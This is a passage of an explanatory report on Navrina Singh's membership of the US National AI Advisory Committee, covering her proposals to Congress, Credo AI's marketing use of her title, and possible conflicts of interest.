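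NIST (2025) invited nominations for NAIAC and several of its other advisory committees in the month the first terms ended. Akin (2025) reported in a newsletter covering August and September that NIST was looking for members again. New members might have to advise on subjects in America's AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's AI strategy of July 2025. This suggests that the administration was at least keeping the committee available for its own purposes rather than dissolving it.

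There is little sign that the committee is active. Its official page, NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, last updated on 22 July 2026, lists no scheduled meetings and still invites nominations. The page no longer names the members, though a list can be requested by email. According to the term dates published in January 2025, only the four members appointed in 2024 would still have unexpired terms. The Law Enforcement Subcommittee's terms ended in March 2026.

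The administration appointed members to a different panel that month, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (White House, *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors*, 2026). Those appointments do not affect who sits on NAIAC.

Singh's service therefore most likely ended in April 2025. The Secretary of Commerce could have given her a second three-year term, and NIST does not publish the current list of members, so she may have been reappointed without an announcement. But NIST's page gives no indication of this, and she would have been serving on a committee with no meetings scheduled.

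## How Singh and Credo AI used the membership in public

Singh's statements to Congress show much more of her own views on AI policy than NAIAC's reports and minutes, which show very little. She made the two main statements on behalf of Credo AI while she served on the committee.

### What Singh asked Congress for

On 29 September 2022, five months after her appointment, Singh testified to a House subcommittee about managing the risks of AI. The other witnesses came from NIST, Georgia Tech and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. She wanted companies to assess an AI system throughout its life, judge it by standards that fit its use, and report the results publicly, according to the hearing transcript (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, *Trustworthy AI*, 2023).

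In *Prepared Testimony of Navrina Singh*, Singh (2022) used two measures of bias to explain why standards should depend on how a system is used. "Parity of outcomes" means that a system gives different groups a benefit at the same rate, and "parity of performance" means that it works equally well for each group. She argued that a lender's system would be unfair if it found Black women creditworthy much less often than white men. But a system that looks for breast cancer should find it more often in women than in men, so the right test there is equal accuracy.

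Even measuring accuracy involves choosing which errors matter most. In cancer screening the worse error is to miss a tumour, while in a phone's face recognition it is to let a stranger in. Singh concluded that no single definition of fairness could cover all AI. She added that assessors should consult the organisation building a system about which performance metrics are acceptable. That is more debatable, since the builder benefits from an easy test.

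Singh also wanted the law to make companies report on how they buy, develop and use AI. She cited Credo AI's customers, some of whom already wrote such reports but kept them private because they did not know how their results compared with their competitors'. She argued that if every company had to publish, the reports would produce benchmarks, which would lead to standards that regulators could enforce.

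Singh called it "a false premise" that regulation would drive American companies abroad or make AI stagnate. At the same hearing, Jordan Crenshaw of the Chamber of Commerce, the country's best-known business lobby, said it was "premature to get into prescriptive regulation".

She went further in November 2023, at one of the forums on AI legislation organised by Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader. In *Written Statement of Navrina Singh* (Singh, 2023), she asked Congress to make companies disclose what percentage of their investment went to AI safety and governance. She imagined a "report card" for every AI system, covering its performance, robustness, fairness and risks. She also proposed sandboxes in which companies could test their safeguards, get feedback from regulators and have a grace period before penalties.

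Singh's most ambitious proposal was an independent federal agency or Cabinet-level post with authority to regulate AI, including the large general-purpose models that other products depend on. She agreed that existing agencies needed more expertise and money, but doubted that they could provide enough protection working separately.

By September 2025, both the political climate and her emphasis had changed. She argued in Axios' *Credo AI CEO says U.S. needs safety standards to win AI race* (2025) that the United States could not compete with China if businesses and consumers did not trust its safety framework. She called President Trump's AI action plan a good start, but wanted the industry to invest more in risk assessment. She said stronger governance meant understanding risks and keeping to a company's own policies and standards, which was not the same as more regulation.

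In 2023 Singh had asked for a regulator, and now she was reassuring people that governance did not require more regulation. These positions are consistent, since a company can govern its AI with or without a regulator. The news item is short and may have left out some of what she said.

Her argument that governance helps companies adopt AI changed much less. In 2022 she cited a report by MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group, which found that leaders in responsible AI were nearly three times as likely as other companies to see business benefits from it. That is only a correlation, and well-run companies may be better both at responsible AI and at benefiting from it. Credo AI made the same case four years later in the invitation to its *AI Trust Summit 2026*, calling governance "the only path to trusting" AI agents.

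### Where Singh and the committee agreed

| Subject | Singh to Congress | NAIAC |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework | Praised it and asked for more attention to particular uses | Wanted agencies to try it and companies to adopt it |
| Company disclosures | Compulsory | Encouraged voluntary risk assessment and proposed a pilot for reporting harm |
| Federal oversight | A body with power to regulate AI | A coordinating officer and a council within government |
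| Smaller organisations | Allowance for the difficulty of adopting standards quickly | Free methods and training from a public-private body |

They also agreed that governance depends on context. In NAIAC's *Year 1 Report* (2023), the chair and vice chair wrote that governance must start with a system's risks and benefits "in a particular use case and for a particular audience". This resembles what Singh has said, but it was a common view. Elham Tabassi, who led NIST's work on trustworthy AI, said at the 2022 hearing that fairness could change with context.

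What Singh asked of Congress differed from the committee's first-year report mainly in how much it would compel companies to do. None of the report's 24 actions would have created a regulator for companies or required them to publish assessments. Singh could support the committee's consensus and still ask Congress for more, because the committee did not present the report as any member's complete opinion.

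The committee also wanted openness for a somewhat different reason. It wrote that people deserve to know when an automated system is making decisions, and should always have a recourse such as human intervention. Singh was concerned about unfair treatment too, and gave the example of a woman who received much less credit than her husband despite their joint income. But the disclosures she proposed were mostly for regulators, competitors and business customers who wanted to compare systems.

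### The title in marketing and biographies

Credo AI made its most commercial use of the membership on its own website. *Our Ethos* calls the company's product the only AI governance platform "deeply integrated into the global policy and standards ecosystem", citing Singh's seat on NAIAC, her roles with the OECD and the World Economic Forum, and her former board seats at the Mozilla Foundation and Mozilla AI. Further down, it lists her appointment alongside a security certification and an award from *Fast Company* magazine, under the heading "Credo AI is trusted by the ones that build trust".

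Credo AI offers Singh's government appointment as a reason to trust its product. It does not claim that NAIAC or the Commerce Department endorsed the platform, but a customer could easily read the list that way, and the ethics rules are meant to prevent members from giving that impression. The rules applied to Singh personally, and it is unclear whether she or the department's ethics staff reviewed the wording, so the page does not establish that she broke a rule.

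Credo AI's *Our Ethos* page had the sentence about NAIAC by April 2024. In August 2025 it still said that the committee "advises President Biden", seven months after he left office and four months after the listed end of Singh's term. The newest event on the page dates from July 2024, so the company had probably neglected to update it.

Elsewhere the title usually appeared in ordinary biographies. AI Speakers Agency's *Navrina Singh* listed it first among her credentials. *Navrina Singh Named to TIME100 AI List for 2025*, from the trade publication TechIntelPro, described her committee role as "shaping national AI policy", which overstates what one member of an advisory panel could do.

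Several organisations continued to use the present tense after her listed term had ended:

- In HumanX's *Navrina Singh*, a biography for a conference in April 2026, the organisers called her a member of the committee, "where she advises the President".
- The University of Southern California's business school still called her a member in May 2026, in USC Marshall's *Navrina Singh*.
- Kumar (2026), in *Navrina Singh wins Wisconsin Alumni Association's 2026 Luminary Award*, wrote in August that she "serves" on the committee.

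Two biographies from 2025, IAPP's *Navrina Singh* and ChIPs Network's *Navrina Singh*, also use the present tense, but they were accurate if written before the term ended. World Economic Forum's *Navrina Singh* avoids the problem by crediting her with shaping AI policy "as a member" of the committee.

These biographies are poor evidence that the Commerce Secretary reappointed her. The USC Marshall and ChIPs Network texts are almost identical, so both organisations probably copied a standard biography, and the copies add no evidence beyond the original.

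The Mozilla roles help explain the error. The OECD's undated *Navrina Singh* lists her as a current member of both NAIAC and a Mozilla board. Most of the later texts use the past tense for Mozilla but still use the present for NAIAC. Someone evidently updated the biography when she left Mozilla, possibly while she was still on the committee, and then didn't update it again.

### Whether her statements carried a disclaimer

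Members were supposed to add a disclaimer when they mentioned NAIAC in their own public statements. At the 2022 hearing, Singh told the subcommittee that she belonged to the committee "advising President Biden". The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's transcript of her opening statement contains no disclaimer.

She probably did not mislead anyone. She introduced herself first as the head of a "venture-backed startup" and presented her proposals as those of Credo AI. Her reference to the committee was also close to the biographical use that the rules allow.

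Singh did not mention NAIAC in her written testimony or her Senate statement, so neither needed a disclaimer. In the Senate statement she promoted Credo AI's "AI Trust Reports", which describe a system's risks and controls. This product would help companies make the kind of disclosure she wanted Congress to require, but she promoted it openly as a chief executive.

### Credo AI's policy work

Credo AI tried to influence the AI Risk Management Framework by sending NIST comments in September 2021, seven months before Singh's appointment to the committee (Credo AI, 2021). The comments drew on work with more than 120 organisations. The company called audit trails "the foundational building block of an accurate understanding of AI risk" and asked NIST to explain what records organisations should keep.

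The company also told NIST that most existing tools served data scientists and engineers. It said organisations needed tools that also involved compliance staff, lawyers and other non-technical people, and that NIST could help by setting standards that encouraged such cooperation. The tools it described resembled Credo AI's own product. The comments show that the company had a commercial interest in the framework, but also that its views did not come from Singh's time on NAIAC.

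Credo AI's platform turns laws, standards and frameworks into "Policy Packs", lists of technical and procedural requirements for an AI system. A customer can test a system against these requirements and generate reports for managers or auditors. The framework was therefore useful as content for the product as well as a source of demand for it.

The company held a webinar on the framework on 2 February 2023, soon after NIST published the final version. Credo AI's *Mastering AI Risks* quotes one of the speakers, Amanda Muller of the defence contractor Northrop Grumman. She said the framework provided a "foundation of what to do" and that Credo AI was helping her company set up its AI governance.

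In February 2024 Credo AI joined a consortium supporting NIST's new AI Safety Institute. *Credo AI is honored to announce our full participation* (Fuelle, Eisenberg and Gamboa, 2024) described this as part of a "longstanding partnership with NIST". NIST also administered NAIAC, so Singh and her company dealt with the same agency in different roles.

Four months later the company commented on NIST's draft guidance for applying the framework to generative AI. Gamboa (2024), in *Credo AI's Comments on NIST's Risk Management Framework GenAI Profile*, suggested separating the risks of a model from those of its outputs, dividing safeguards into smaller steps, and specifying what evidence each step required. These changes would have made the guidance easier to build into software, but would also have helped companies that used no governance platform. Gamboa did not mention Singh's seat, but ended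 by advertising Credo AI's own tools for adopting the framework.

Evi Fuelle is the clearest link between the company's policy staff and NAIAC. The committee's first-year report thanks her, among others, for supporting its work, but does not name her employer or describe her contribution. According to IAPP's *Evi Fuelle*, she advised the European Union's delegation in Washington from 2019 to 2022 and then joined Credo AI. Credo AI's *Evi Fuelle* gives her title as Global Policy Director, but does not say when she received it. She was probably working for Credo AI when the report came out in May 2023, though her position then is uncertain.

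If Fuelle was helping Singh, that would not be surprising, because the members were unpaid and had other full-time jobs, so some of them must have needed help from their staff. But it would make the formal separation between Singh's seat and her company less clear, since Fuelle's job at Credo AI included using policy knowledge to inform the product.

Fuelle later moved to Scale AI, according to Atlantic Council's *Evi Fuelle*. Aspen Security Forum's *Akanksha Ray* lists Ray, who came from Intel, as Credo AI's Director of Global Policy. The company has also continued to add standards from outside government. In September 2026 it announced that it was building AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, into its platform, and promoted this as a better path to independent audits.

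### The question of interest

Credo AI could gain from the prestige of Singh's membership and from the committee's advice, since wider use of the framework would probably have raised demand for governance software. Her proposals to Congress would probably have helped the company even more, because they would have required disclosure across the private sector.

NAIAC did not adopt those proposals, which would have brought Singh's company the greatest commercial benefit. The committee did not publish its working groups' private discussions, so it is unclear whether she tried to steer it towards her company's interests and had little success, was talked out of it by other members, or never tried.

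Financial disclosure, recusal and collective voting offered some protection against conflicts of interest, but the recusal rule did not cover broad policy, where a governance company could gain most.

The mix of members probably helped more, because the companies represented on the committee had different interests. A business that sells AI may prefer light documentation requirements, while one that sells documentation tools benefits from heavier ones. The academics, non-profit leaders and trade unionist had other priorities.

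There is also a good case for having someone like Singh on the committee. She knew from her customers why companies kept their assessments private, which an outsider might not have guessed. A panel of people who had never tried to apply AI principles inside a company would probably have given less practical advice.

That experience is biased, however, because most organisations that hire a governance company have already decided that they want governance. When Singh told Congress that companies were asking for guidance, she was describing a group that was probably keener on it than average. Her evidence is more convincing on how companies can assess AI than on whether the law should require them to.

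Credo AI could use Singh's appointment to impress customers even if she never influenced a recommendation, and neither recusal nor collective voting prevents that. The company could have avoided much of this problem by giving the dates of her service and keeping the appointment out of its product marketing.
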